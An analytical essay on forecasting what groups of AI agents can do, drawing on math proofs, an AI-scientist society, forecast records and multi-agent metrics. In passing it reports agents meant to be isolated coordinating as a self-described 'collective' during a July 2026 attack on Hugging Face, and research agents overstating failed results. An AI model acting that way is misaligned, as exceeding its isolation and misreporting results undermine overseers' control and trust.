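The closest thing to a comparison was unplanned. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working in his spare time, had been using AI models to work on the same family of problems. By August 22 they had a computer-checked proof that the Euler equations can break down under a smooth outside force, and an unchecked proof for an easier version of Navier–Stokes.

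Their progress had been slow for most of the previous year. But Understanding AI's *OpenAI spent millions to solve this famous math problem* quotes Buckmaster as writing that a mathematician and a language model "can now do all this work in a month". Two experts with AI help thus made substantial progress without a 10,000-agent group. They did not reach the full result, and their expertise may have replaced much of the searching that OpenAI's agents had to do.

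The independence of the two efforts is also disputed. Both used the same broad approach, which Buckmaster said almost nobody else was working on, and he suggested that OpenAI's researchers or agents may have had access to his team's work. OpenAI says neither its researchers nor its agents saw any of that work before publication. It says anonymised data from the pair's use of its products is unlikely to have helped improve its models, but it cannot rule this out.

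This matters for prediction as well as for priority, because finding a proof is much easier for agents that start with the right approach. Peter Woit of Columbia University argued in *A Modest Proposal* that mathematicians who use AI agents should publish their exact methods, as experimental scientists do. He wanted OpenAI to disclose its prompts, the agents and training data it used, and when it did each part of the work. Others could then judge what the agents had to discover for themselves.

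### Computer-checked versions of known proofs

Agents that put a known proof into a form a computer can check have an easier target. People choose the theorem, know it is true, and can give the agents a written proof. The uncertainty is whether the agents can fill in every missing step and keep thousands of pieces consistent.

The 11-day proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was one such project. According to Anthropic, dozens of agents worked on it under one researcher. In October 2026, the company Axiom Math completed another, for the classification of finite simple groups, which are the building blocks of every finite system of symmetries. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* describes how dozens of agents, directed by Axiom staff, worked through a human proof of about 15,000 pages in 24 days. The agents also found errors in the published arguments, most of them minor.

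The earlier failures on Fermat's Last Theorem, from before agents had a good shared record, would have been a poor guide to later results. But a forecaster who knew why those attempts had failed had reason to expect improvement. The work divides naturally into separate statements, and the checker immediately shows whether an agent's proof of a statement is right. Clearing a level gave similar feedback in Park and colleagues' games.

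The later run, with 999 helpers, took under 29 hours and was about nine times as fast as the 11-day project. The number of agents may explain only part of this difference, because the two runs also organised their agents differently and the later one came after people knew the job was possible. A cleaner test would run one agent, a few dozen and a thousand with the same model and the same shared record, and compare how long they took and which parts they never finished.

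### A society of AI scientists

There is no agreed way to check whether a research question was worth asking. From August 19 to November 12, 2026, AI agents in 35 laboratories ran their own research on alphaXiv, a website where scientists discuss papers that have not yet been peer reviewed. The laboratories had links to Stanford, MIT, ETH Zurich and other institutions. People chose broad themes and set computing budgets, while the agents chose hypotheses, designed experiments and analysed the results.

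The agents published 936 studies, mostly about AI itself, such as how to train language models further and understand their inner workings. According to the preprint, which Times Higher Education quotes, each agent typically led a single study, so there were about as many agents as studies. They exchanged about 9,500 messages in 229 chat rooms they had created.

Two AI judges compared 202 of the agents' papers with similar recent papers by people, without knowing which were which. The site iXBT gave their average scores out of 10 in *Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом* (2026):

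| Criterion | Agents' papers | Human papers |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental rigour | 9.02 | 7.00 |
| Match between claims and evidence | 9.32 | 7.23 |
| Novelty | 7.05 | 7.45 |
| Significance | 7.04 | 7.34 |

The gap in novelty looks much larger on another measure in the same study. Of the human papers, 89% introduced a new method, concept or type of problem, compared with only 20% of the agents' papers. Without human direction, the agents tended to study small open-weight models and make minor changes to existing benchmarks.

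The scores for rigour may be too generous to the agents. The study found that reviewers who read only a paper's text missed flaws that showed up when someone ran its code and data. Agents often overstated what a failed experiment had shown and overlooked mistakes in their own code. The judges rated the papers from their text, so a carefully worded paper could score well even if its experiment was faulty. The scores of human papers have the same problem, but it would favour whichever group had worse code and described it more carefully.

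#### What a single agent had done

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) reports a July 2026 test in which an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 started from the same points as two human teams preparing conference papers. The agent had six days and a computing budget, but no scientific help. People surveyed about the test gave a median probability of 30% that a paper would earn at least a weak acceptance, and most who expected failure cited a lack of creativity and judgement.

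Researchers who wrote the two human papers then reviewed the agent's versions on a scale from 1 to 6. They scored one a 2 and the other a 1, and criticised both for badly motivated experiments, unclear writing and a lack of novelty. These criticisms fit the reasons people had given for expecting failure, but the result is a weak test of the 30% figure. If each paper had a 30% chance of acceptance and the outcomes were independent, both would be rejected about half the time.

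These rejections do not show that the society did better than a lone agent would have. Human experts judged the solo papers against the standard of a leading conference, while AI judges compared the society's papers with ordinary preprints. The agents in the two projects also had different tasks.

#### What communication added

To measure the society's effect, researchers would have to repeat the 12 weeks with the same agents and budgets but no chat rooms. Many of the studies might have turned out much the same without them, because the agents sent only about ten messages per study, far fewer than the 270 that each of OpenAI's agents sent in 88 hours. In some useful exchanges, agents criticised each other's plans and redid calculations after objections, but the preprint concludes that interaction "was not sufficient by itself to ensure scientific rigour".

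One laboratory's *Journal of Agent Research*, which started in the final week, illustrates how hard it is to separate the society's contribution from that of its tools. Agents wrote, edited and reviewed the papers, and the reviewers ran each paper's code as well as reading the text. This caught errors that reading alone had missed. But a single agent could also rerun its own code, so the improvement may have come from rerunning the experiments rather than from having a second agent do it.

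Other evidence about groups of research agents is discouraging. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a survey of the field, cites one study in which teams of agents performed worse than their best member and another in which research agents explored a narrower range of questions than people do. According to the survey, many of the tests it covers used older models and may underestimate what current groups can do.

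### Organisation that nobody assigned

Some habits that developed in the society of AI scientists concern behaviour more than capability. Agents in its communities commonly publicly withdrew mistaken claims before publishing a paper, and reported negative results as often as positive ones. One agent posted an "important correction" to its own main finding instead of waiting until the end of the project. An observer might have predicted the quality of the papers fairly well without predicting these norms.

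Self-organisation can also affect what a group can do. According to Understanding AI, hundreds of OpenAI agents that were meant to be isolated formed teams and divided up their work without instructions during a July 2026 attack on the AI company Hugging Face. Investigators judged that the group had reached milestones that one agent probably could not have reached.

Whether an observer could have expected agents to form teams without instructions depends on what the observer knew about their training. OpenAI now sometimes trains its models alongside other agents, gives them tools for sending messages and encourages them to pursue goals together. An observer who knew this would have had good reason to expect agents to divide up work, even without knowing what they would use the skill for.

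Someone who had seen only earlier models would probably have expected the opposite. Brown said developers had trained those models to reason alone, and that messages from other agents disrupted their reasoning. In June 2025 he compared the AIs of that time to cavemen because they worked in isolation. He called cooperation "a very difficult thing to train", and credited the later improvement mainly to models becoming more general and powerful. Tests of how well older agents worked together therefore went out of date quickly, and a forecaster would also have needed to know how training was changing.

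### What one success can establish

A computer-checked proof is unusually strong evidence of capability. We now know that a group of agents, with people steering it, can solve a Millennium problem. That conclusion doesn't depend on whether the group was necessary, how much the run cost or whether anyone predicted it.

A single success says much less about how often the same group would succeed. If its chance of finding the proof had been only 10%, the run would still have succeeded one time in ten, and nobody has published a second attempt from the same starting point. OpenAI also began with six Millennium problems and reported a solution to one. If the agents had a 10% chance on each and the outcomes were independent, they would have solved at least one about 47% of the time. A forecaster could therefore have been doubtful about every individual problem and still have thought one success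 about as likely as not. (The same model worked on all six, so the outcomes were probably not independent, but the number of attempts still matters.)

Failures on the other problems are also hard to interpret. OpenAI moved agents away from them after the Euler result, so those problems received less time and computation than Navier–Stokes did. A record of the attempts would be more useful to forecasters if it included how far each group of agents got and why people stopped or redirected it.

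OpenAI's smaller run may be the best one to repeat for the missing comparison. Nearly 100 agents worked on the Euler problem for about 50 hours, or around 5,000 agent-hours, which is less than 1% of what 10,000 agents would use in 88 hours. Repeating it several times with messaging between agents and several times without would use far fewer agent-hours than repeating the Navier–Stokes run. The researchers would have to use the model as it was in early September and block access to later publications, because otherwise the agents might have read the proof.

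## How past forecasts of AI abilities turned out

OpenAI published no forecast for its Navier–Stokes run, but other people had been forecasting for years when AI would solve such a problem. Comparing these forecasts with what happened shows how far ahead people can predict AI abilities and which mistakes they repeat. Few of the forecasts were about groups of agents, so most of this evidence concerns AI systems in general.

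### Eighteen months of underestimates

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of progress with what various people, including himself, had expected. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. The heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

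Some of the forecasts come from LEAP, a forecasting panel that Todd joined in August 2025:

| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath (very hard maths problems with known answers) | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming) | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
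| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves an open maths problem such as a Millennium problem | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers in December 2024: about 2054 | September 2026 |

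Todd's two benchmark forecasts were higher than most people's but still far too low. He gives two main reasons. First, AI had been improving faster since 2024, but in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether that would last, so he often picked a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. The faster trend continued. Second, he underestimated how quickly low scores can grow. A score that starts at 2% and doubles every six months reaches 32% in two years, but someone who expects it to gain two points every six months would forecast 10%. Scores can't keep doubling for long, because they can't pass 100%. Todd had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and says his forecasts were more accurate after that.

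The misses probably share a cause, so they are weaker evidence than the same number of independent errors would be. Anyone who expected progress to return to its old trend would have forecast too little progress in both mathematics and programming, so several misses may come from a single mistake about the pace of progress.

Some people expected progress sooner than it came. According to *2025 in AI predictions*, Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium problem in 2025, and Victor Taelin was willing to bet that by the end of that year his company would have an algorithm that proved theorems as well as he did. Neither happened. But the Navier–Stokes proof came only about eight months after McLau's deadline, and about 28 years before the AI researchers' median date.

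Raising every forecast would also have led to errors. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected AI to have little effect on GDP and employment by now. Todd's median forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies' revenue at the end of 2026 may turn out too high.

There is some evidence that forecasters learn from their errors. CSET describes real-money forecasting contests that Jacob Steinhardt of UC Berkeley ran on the future scores of language models. In 2021, researchers greatly underestimated models' 2022 scores. Their forecasts a year later, for 2023, were much more accurate.

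### Late forecasts and missing ideas

Todd expected models to score 97% on FrontierMath in 2030. They reached 94% in September 2026, so he foresaw the ability but was wrong about the date by more than three years. That error would be a serious problem for someone who had to prepare for 2026, but it doesn't support the strong claim that people cannot anticipate the ability at all.

Todd also misjudged what solving a major open problem in mathematics would require. He gave AI a 7% chance of solving one by December 2027, partly because he expected a large gap between answering hard questions with known answers and having new insights.

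Before the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians, people betting on prediction markets put the chance of an AI winning gold at under 20%. The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer* reported that an experimental OpenAI model solved five of the six problems under contest conditions and scored 35 points out of 42, enough for a gold medal.

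One such result is weak evidence that the odds were wrong, because an event with a 20% chance happens one time in five. The markets also used slightly stricter criteria than OpenAI's test. The reasoning behind the low expectations is more informative. In June, the mathematician Terence Tao said that Olympiad problems were too difficult for AI to solve in real time, and that nobody could hire enough people to grade long proofs during training. In The Decoder's view, both Tao and the markets' traders assumed that a model would need expert feedback on every step of its proofs. OpenAI said that it had found a more general way to train the model and had not trained it specifically for Olympiad problems. Arbital's warning about methods that a forecaster has not thought of therefore applies to researchers' training methods as well as to the methods AI systems use.

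A record like Todd's includes only abilities that someone thought to ask about, so the forecasts in it can be wrong only about when an ability will arrive or how strong it will be. None of the questions in the table asks whether agents would form teams without instructions, as they did in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”* calls this teamwork one of the most surprising aspects of the attack, and reports that the agents referred to themselves as a "collective" and that some made sacrifices for the group's goal. Because no question covered this teamwork, failing to foresee it didn't lower any forecaster's score. Records of past forecasts therefore make people look better at anticipating abilities than they are, by an unknown amount.

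### Sudden jumps in single models

Before groups of agents attracted much attention, researchers had a related argument about single models. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei and colleagues listed abilities that larger models had and smaller ones lacked, and wrote that people could not predict them by extrapolating from the smaller models. In one widely cited example, models mostly failed at three-digit addition until they reached a certain size, then suddenly got much better.

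Schaeffer and colleagues replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps came from how researchers scored the models. An all-or-nothing score gives no credit for getting two out of three digits right. When Schaeffer and colleagues instead counted the digits or other pieces of text they would have to change to correct an answer, the models improved smoothly, and this measure predicted the jumps in the original score.

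A longer task makes the effect easier to see. Suppose that a model has to get 20 steps in a row right, that its errors are independent, and that it cannot go back and fix a mistake. If it gets each step right with probability a, it completes the task with probability

a²⁰

| Accuracy on each step | Success on a 20-step task | Longest task it completes at least 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1% | 1 step |
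| 85% | 4% | 1 step |
| 90% | 12% | 2 steps |
| 95% | 36% | 4 steps |
| 99% | 82% | 22 steps |

On a test with 50 such tasks, a model with 80% accuracy per step would more likely than not score zero, while a model with 95% accuracy would solve about 18. Someone who had measured accuracy per step could have predicted this difference, though the two scores alone might make it look as if an ability had appeared suddenly.

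The two groups disagreed less than it seemed. Wei and colleagues had themselves warned that all-or-nothing scores might make gradual improvement look like emergence. According to CSET, a committee of the US House of Representatives nonetheless wrote that statistical analysis had "debunked" their work. Schaeffer and colleagues did not deny that the all-or-nothing score may be the one that matters in practice, since a program that almost works is often of little use.

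The more serious problem for forecasting is that Schaeffer and colleagues found their smooth measures after the jumps had happened. A forecaster has to choose the measure beforehand, which is easy for addition but hard for open-ended work. CSET gives the example of a RAND Corporation experiment that tested whether language models helped people plan biological attacks. Devising and scoring the plans took hundreds of hours, and it isn't obvious what smaller skill one could track to predict when a model would become useful for such planning.

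Developers can also find ways to get more from a model after training it. For instance, asking a model to think step by step can make it much better at maths without further training. Joining agents into a group is another such technique, so a test of a model on its own may understate what people will get from it later.

In 2025, the independent evaluator METR began publishing a measure that partly avoids the problem. Its time horizon is the length of task, in hours of a skilled person's work, that a model completes at a given success rate, such as 80%. It resembles the last column of the table and doesn't get stuck at 0% or 100%. Todd did much better with this measure than with benchmark percentages, since his forecast of about six hours by the end of 2026 looked on track in October. Most other forecasters said three hours and were too low, so the measure alone doesn't guarantee a good forecast.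 FrontierMath scores also rose quickly, from 40% at the end of 2025 to 94% in September 2026, and most forecasters would have guessed too low, whether or not the rise counts as a jump.

A jump can also appear as a group grows, by the same arithmetic as in the eight-level game where agents shared their progress. If every agent tries every step with 80% accuracy and independent errors, and a perfect checker passes on any correct result, one agent completes the 20-step task 1% of the time, two complete it 44% of the time and three 85%. The agents' skills stay the same, and anyone who knew their accuracy per step could have predicted these success rates.

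### A failed forecast about teamwork

Ethan Mollick, who teaches managers and has published management research, made one of the few recorded forecasts about groups of agents. He expected that people would have to manage agents much as they manage staff, deciding how to delegate work and who should report to whom. Getting a group to work well would take careful design, like building a company, and people would need time to learn how. Instead, newer agents learned to organise the work themselves, and Mollick says in One Useful Thing's *The Dot and the Swarm* that he got "something fairly large wrong".

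The expectation was reasonable at the time. According to Understanding AI, OpenAI still presented groups of agents as formal hierarchies at its 2025 developer conference. But Noam Brown of OpenAI had long thought the field was on the wrong track because its methods needed too much human guidance.

Mollick explains his error by the "bitter lesson", the idea in AI research that general methods with more computation tend to overtake hand-designed systems. He had already seen this happen with prompts. People once wrote elaborate instructions for every step, but newer models planned the steps better themselves. He thought management would be an exception because people have worked on it for so long without fully figuring it out.

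### What a million AI researchers would add

Forecasts about much larger groups mostly come from economic models of what would happen if AI systems did AI research. Better software would let the same computers run more of these systems, which would improve the software further. Whether this loop speeds up depends on how much each extra system adds to the research.

Naam compares the assumptions in two such models. Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth assume in an illustrative model that twice as many researchers produce twice as many papers. Alan Chan and colleagues (2026) assume that doubling research labour makes software improve about 2.6 times as fast from the same starting level. With 100 times as many researchers, output would be 100 times as high under the first assumption and about 570 times as high under the second. With Toby Ord's exponent for parallel work, it would be only 10 to 25 times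 as high.

These differences matter because the loop compounds them. A simple version of the models is

speed of improvement = c × N^λ / S^β

Here S is the efficiency of the software, N is the number of AI researchers, λ measures how much extra researchers help, β measures how much harder improvements become as the software gets better, and c is a constant. If the number of researchers grows in proportion to S, each doubling of S multiplies the speed by 2^(λ − β). The loop therefore accelerates only if λ is larger than β.

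Suppose β is 1, so that improvements become twice as hard with every doubling. Under Chan and colleagues' assumption, λ is about 1.4 and each doubling speeds up progress by 30%. Under Davidson and Eth's, λ is 1 and the speed of progress stays the same. If λ is 0.6, each doubling slows progress by 24%.

Naam thinks the true returns from adding agents are lower still. He reads experiments with larger teams as showing logarithmic or worse gains on hard problems. If returns are logarithmic, every tenfold increase in agents adds the same amount, so going from one agent to a billion would add only four and a half times as much as going from one to a hundred. He also notes that token use per researcher at OpenAI rose 124-fold while the number of experiments each researcher ran rose only 1.6-fold. Naam's *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* estimates that the whole feedback loop would have to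 be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself.

The comparison is useful because the models' figures are assumptions, whereas Naam at least starts from measurements. But they address different questions. Davidson, Eth and Chan ask how fast a large population of researchers, who can spread out over many projects, improves software. Naam's experiments test how much a group improves on particular hard problems, and he accepts that output can grow in proportion to the number of agents when their jobs are independent. Benchmark scores also have to flatten as they approach 100%, whatever the returns to research are. And a billion agents is ten million times the hundred in his first comparison. Naam says there is less experimental data than he would like.

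Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* agrees with Naam about the direction and argues that the more computation and agents people apply to a problem, the more loss and repetition they get. Epoch AI adds that better technology may increase the amount of research effort that people can use at once, as well as the amount available, so forecasts of an acceleration need an estimate of how quickly the usable amount grows. If it grows quickly, a λ measured on today's agents will soon be too low. Mollick's mistake is a small example of how this could happen.

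It is too early to say which side is right, and some of the claims would be hard to score even years from now. Naam expects no sudden explosion to superintelligence "anytime soon", which sets no deadline. He also finds it hard to imagine even billions of copies of today's models making repeated breakthroughs on the hardest problems. Breakthroughs by later models would not refute that, and nobody can run a billion agents to check. His predictions about newly released Anthropic data, which he calls a natural experiment, should be easier to settle. He concedes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he "could well be next".

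### Errors about models and errors about groups

A group's result is the solo baseline plus the collective gain, so an error in forecasting it has two parts:

error for the group = error for the solo baseline + error for the collective gain

Suppose a forecaster expects one agent to solve 30% of a set of tasks and a group using the same amount of computation to solve 40%. The actual figures are 60% and 75%. The forecast for the group is 35 points too low, of which 30 points come from underestimating the single agent and 5 from underestimating what the group adds.

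Todd's record doesn't allow this calculation, because each question has a single number as its answer and doesn't specify how many agents may work on the task. The benchmark errors probably come mostly from the models, since Todd attributes them to the faster general trend, but he lists the software that turns models into agents as one cause of that trend. The Olympiad result is less clear, because OpenAI did not disclose its system's design and The Decoder mentions hints that the system may have consisted of several agents.

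Researchers surveyed in 2024 expected no AI, single or grouped, to solve a Millennium problem until about 2054. The proof then came from a new model and about 10,000 agents working together. There was no run of the model alone for comparison, so this forecasting error also can't be divided between the model and the group. If Brown is right that the group contributed little, the error was almost entirely about the model.

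Mollick's error was clearly about groups, but it also arose because the models had learned to organise their own work, so the two kinds of error partly overlap.

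## Why the claim is hard to test

Mollick could tell that he had been wrong about teamwork because he had said beforehand what he expected. People who call groups of agents unpredictable rarely do this, and they often word the claim so that no result could count against it. The wording is easy to fix, but running enough large groups to test the improved claim is expensive, and companies hold most of the useful records.

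### Claims that no result can refute

People usually say "nobody could have predicted this" after an event, but it is a claim about what people knew beforehand. Checking it requires knowing who tried to predict the result, what information they had and what they predicted. If nobody tried, we don't know whether an attempt would have failed. Ronald and colleagues complained that artificial-life researchers sometimes record a surprise as emergent behaviour without looking for its cause. They also pointed out that people are easily surprised, and they cared more about how hard an observer has to work to connect the result to the rules that produced it.

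"Some ability will surprise us" names no ability and no date. A single surprise would confirm it, and correct forecasts could never refute it because the surprise might still come next year. Adding a date and a list of tasks makes the claim refutable, but it can still be too easy to confirm. Suppose forecasters give a group of AI systems a 4% chance of completing each of 50 tasks by the end of 2027, and these probabilities are right. If the outcomes are independent, the group has an 87% chance of completing at least one task, so a surprise is likely even though the forecasts are right. The chance of completing six or more is less than 2%. A critic who predicts at least six could therefore be proved wrong, and if the prediction came true, it would be strong evidence against the forecasts.

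A defender of the strong claim can also dismiss a correct forecast by saying that the predicted ability was not really emergent, as Ronald and colleagues said of the wall-following robot. If the definition of emergence includes surprise, "nobody can foresee emergent abilities" is true whatever happens. To avoid this, both sides need to agree before the run on which results will count, using a criterion that doesn't mention surprise. For example, they could count any task that a group completes in most runs but that a single agent with the same total computation rarely completes.

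A test must also specify the predictor's limits. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) defines predictability for a stated set of tasks, systems and users at a stated time. *PredictaBoard* (2025), which deals with single language models, also limits how much computation a predictor may use and what it may see, and can, for instance, withhold the model's answers. Under such limits, calling a group unpredictable means that no predictor within them does better than a simple guess. One predictor that did better would refute the claim. Repeated failures would support it but not prove it, since another predictor might have a better method.

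### The cost of repeating a run

Hammond and colleagues list expense as one reason experiments on large groups of advanced agents are so difficult. Forecasters need success rates, which take many runs to measure. If a group succeeds half the time, a rate measured over 20 runs will typically be off by about 11 percentage points. At public token prices, 20 repeats of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes work would cost about $130 million, so it is not surprising that the company had not tried a smaller group for comparison.

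Hammond and colleagues suggest studying a narrow field with smaller models trained to imitate more advanced ones. This would be much cheaper, but researchers would still have to run the advanced models now and then to check that the smaller ones also match them in groups. A small model that matches a large one when working alone may respond differently to another agent's message.

### Dividing the credit

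Even when a group of AI systems succeeds, it is hard to tell what the group contributed. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, re-examined nine published studies of groups of language models. A group beat a single answer from one model in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of these the advantage disappeared when the group was compared with several independent answers combined without communication, for example by a vote.

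One of the nine studies shows how this happens. A single agent was right 67.0% of the time on average. Taking the most common of five agents' first answers, before any debate, raised accuracy to 74.7%, and debate then lowered it to 71.5%. Debate seems to help if it is compared only with a single agent, but the gain came from having five answers.

The figure of 53 out of 123 is not an estimate for the whole field. Six of the nine studies were sceptical audits, and most of the 53 advantages were small enough to be due to chance.

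Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also proposes a rule for what such comparisons can establish. A comparison shows that communication helped if the group beats a baseline that used at least as much of the relevant resource. It shows that communication did not help if a baseline that used no more of it matches or beats the group. Any other result leaves the question open. The six resources to consider include total tokens, money, time and tool use. Nobody can match all six at once, so experimenters should declare, before they see the results, which ones they will match.

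A matched baseline can still mislead. In one of Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's experiments, five agents running Llama 3.1 8B had to choose among four candidates. All of them saw evidence that favoured a wrong candidate, and each also saw part of the evidence for the right one:

| Set-up | Right answers |
|---|---|
| One agent with all the evidence | 92.5% |
| Five agents that debated | 18.2% |
| A vote among 30 answers based on partial evidence, at about the same cost as the debate | 1.0% |
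| Five agents that received messages about other questions | 24.8% |
| Random guessing | 25% |

Debate seems to have added 17 points compared with the vote. But agents did at least as well when the other agents' messages were irrelevant, though this version used more tokens. The irrelevant messages probably helped by getting agents to abandon wrong answers. An experiment meant to show that agents benefit from what they tell each other therefore needs a placebo as well as a matched budget.

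How a group divides a long text can also matter. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) found that groups had an advantage on equal budgets only when the single agent had enough trouble using the text it was given. The group may do better then because each member has less to read.

Sometimes one member accounts for most of a team's performance. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (Żywot, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that teams of small models could outperform much larger single models, even when the larger ones had tools. The teams' results depended mainly on the lead agent's ability, and much less on its helpers.

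There may also be no correct way to split the credit between the group and the shared record of its work. Suppose a single agent solves 10% of a set of tasks with or without the record, a group without the record also solves 10%, and a group with it solves 60%. Removing either the group or the record lowers the score by 50 points, which is the entire gain. A percentage such as Noam Brown's "less than 10%" for the group therefore depends on which is removed first.

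### Other practical obstacles

A test setting may be too unlike the one where people will use the agents. Hammond and colleagues describe a trade-off between making a simulation detailed enough to predict real events and keeping it simple enough to run and analyse. They recommend measuring how well test results match what later happens in real use. Forecasters could then correct for the difference, but only after some groups of agents have been in use for a while.

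Some effects of size are gradual, and small tests can reveal them. Hammond and colleagues had GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles in different styles. At first, it could answer about 96% of factual questions from the articles. By the eighth rewrite, this had fallen below 60%. Losing about 6% of the remaining answers at each step would produce that decline, so someone who had measured the first two or three rewrites could have predicted it. There is less warning before a tipping size like those in the naming games, and an experimenter who can test only four or five group sizes may miss one.

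Models also go out of date while researchers are still studying them. *The Collaboration Tax* (Sun, Wang et al., 2026) tested 11 models on 32 tasks that one agent could do alone, and measured how much performance dropped when two agents had to coordinate. The loss fell steadily as models became more capable. A study of last year's agents will therefore tend to exaggerate how badly this year's agents work together. However, the trend is regular enough for forecasters to extrapolate.

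Finally, outsiders lack the records they would need to test the claim. Hammond and colleagues note that some proposed measures of emergence need information about agents that third parties, and even other developers, cannot get. Developers may need to test their agents together, but worry about revealing commercial secrets. Hammond and colleagues suggest that governments could help arrange such tests through AI safety institutes. Access to failed runs would be especially useful, because if a company tries ten groups of agents and describes only the two that succeeded, readers don't learn that the other eight failed.

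### A way to detect coordination

One tool can already distinguish a coordinated group from a mere collection of agents. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025, revised 2026) uses a guessing game in which ten agents each name a whole number from 0 to 50, and the numbers must add up to a hidden target. The agents can't see each other's guesses and don't know how many others there are. After each round, they learn only whether the total was too high or too low.

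Agents that all behave alike will usually fail. If the target is 83 and ten agents all guess 8, their total of 80 is too low. If they all then guess 9, their total of 90 is too high, and the group can alternate between the two forever. To reach 83, some agents have to guess differently from the others, for example seven guessing 8 and three guessing 9.

#### Information that only the pair carries

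Riedl looked for synergy, which is information that several agents carry jointly and none carries alone. Suppose two people each toss a coin, and we want to know whether the coins match. Seeing one coin doesn't help at all, but seeing both gives us the answer. If both people instead report the same toss, either report is enough to know the result, so the information is redundant.

For two agents i and j, the method divides what their present guesses reveal about the pair's next guesses into four parts:

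I(Xᵢ, Xⱼ; T) = Uᵢ + Uⱼ + R + S

Here Xᵢ and Xⱼ are the present guesses, T is the pair of next guesses, and I is the total information, measured in bits (one bit answers a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely). Uᵢ and Uⱼ are the information found only in agent i's guess and only in agent j's, R is the information found in either guess alone, and S is the synergy. S is one bit in the matching-coins example, R is one bit in the example with one shared toss, and the other parts are zero in both.

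Riedl calculated this for every pair in a group and took the median. He also tested whether the group's error predicted its next error better than the summed contributions of the individual guesses did, and whether sets of three agents jointly predicted the next error.

#### Ruling out false signals

These calculations can indicate synergy even in random data, especially when a game lasts only a few rounds. Riedl therefore compared each group's record with scrambled versions of it. Swapping guesses between agents within a round destroys any stable roles, and shifting guesses in time disrupts how agents respond to each other. If the coordination is real, the original record should show a stronger signal than the scrambled ones.

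He also simulated simple agents that all halve the range in the same way after each hint. They can solve the game only when the target is divisible by the group size. Subtracting their behaviour removes patterns that come from agents following the same hints without coordinating.

#### What the tests found

Riedl ran 600 groups of GPT-4.1 agents under three sets of instructions. Some agents received only the rules, some also received a persona, and some received both plus advice to think about what others might guess. In the test of pairs, 32% of groups showed significant synergy, compared with the 5% expected by chance. Only 3.5% of individual groups passed the test based on the whole group's error, although tests that pooled the groups did find an effect.

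The instruction to think about others changed how groups coordinated. Agents developed more distinct roles, and groups of three agents reliably predicted the next error only under this instruction. But the groups did not solve the game significantly more often. Neither synergy nor redundancy alone predicted success. Groups did better when they had both, which makes sense because the agents need to aim for the same total while making different guesses.

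Results from four other models make the gap between structure and ability clearer. The ranges cover the three sets of instructions:

| Model | Groups that solved the game | Groups whose agents behaved distinctly |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.5–14% | 80–92% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53–61% | 68–86% |
| Qwen3 | 51–71% | 89–97% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60–75% | 64–86% |

Agents running the smallest model differed from each other about as often as agents running larger models did, but their groups rarely won. The frequency of these differences alone would have given no reason to expect such a low success rate.

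The method also needs a record of the group at work, so it cannot predict what an untried group will do, though it might help during a trial run. Riedl related success to synergy and redundancy in the first ten rounds, but he did not use the result to forecast how new groups would perform, and about 23% of games had ended by then.

The game also does not show that groups add an ability. A single agent that chose the total itself could find any target from 0 to 500 in at most nine guesses by halving the range each time. Riedl borrowed the game from research on human groups to isolate coordination, and does not claim that the group beats one agent.

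### A proposed measure of collective gain

In February 2026, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of Collective AI*, argued that people build groups of agents largely by trial and error. They want researchers to change one feature of a group at a time and report its collaboration gain:

Γ = Φ_M / Φ_S

Φ_M is the group's performance and Φ_S is the best a single agent can achieve with the same resources. A Γ (gamma) above 1 means collaboration helped. The best use of the single agent's budget depends on the task. For a set of maths problems, it makes many separate attempts and gets credit for every problem it solves at least once, while to write a computer program, it spends the whole budget thinking and revising.

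Γ is a ratio, so it is easy to compare across tasks with different units, but it exaggerates small gains when the single agent scores close to zero. An improvement from 1% to 2% gives a Γ of 2, while one from 60% to 90% gives 1.5. In the game LP85, where single agents never succeeded, Γ is undefined. The collective gain is a difference, which avoids this problem, so it is better to report both measures.

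Fan and colleagues tried the measure on one programming job, with a budget of 20,000 tokens. A single agent scored 0.27 for software quality. Three agents with different roles scored 0.34, a Γ of 1.26. When the researchers gave the programmer's role to a specialised coding model, the score rose to 0.50 and Γ to 1.85. They expected two more programmers to improve the code, but adding them lowered the score to 0.17 and Γ to 0.63, apparently because the second programmer couldn't handle all the files it received and reduced them to one simple script.

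The 1.85 figure is probably too high. Fan and colleagues say the single agent should use the most capable model in the group, but the single agent's score stayed at 0.27 after the coding model joined, so some of the improvement may come from the better model. The team was also wrong about the effect of extra programmers. This is useful evidence that intuition can fail even with five agents, but it comes from one job, and nobody recorded how confident the team was in its expectation.

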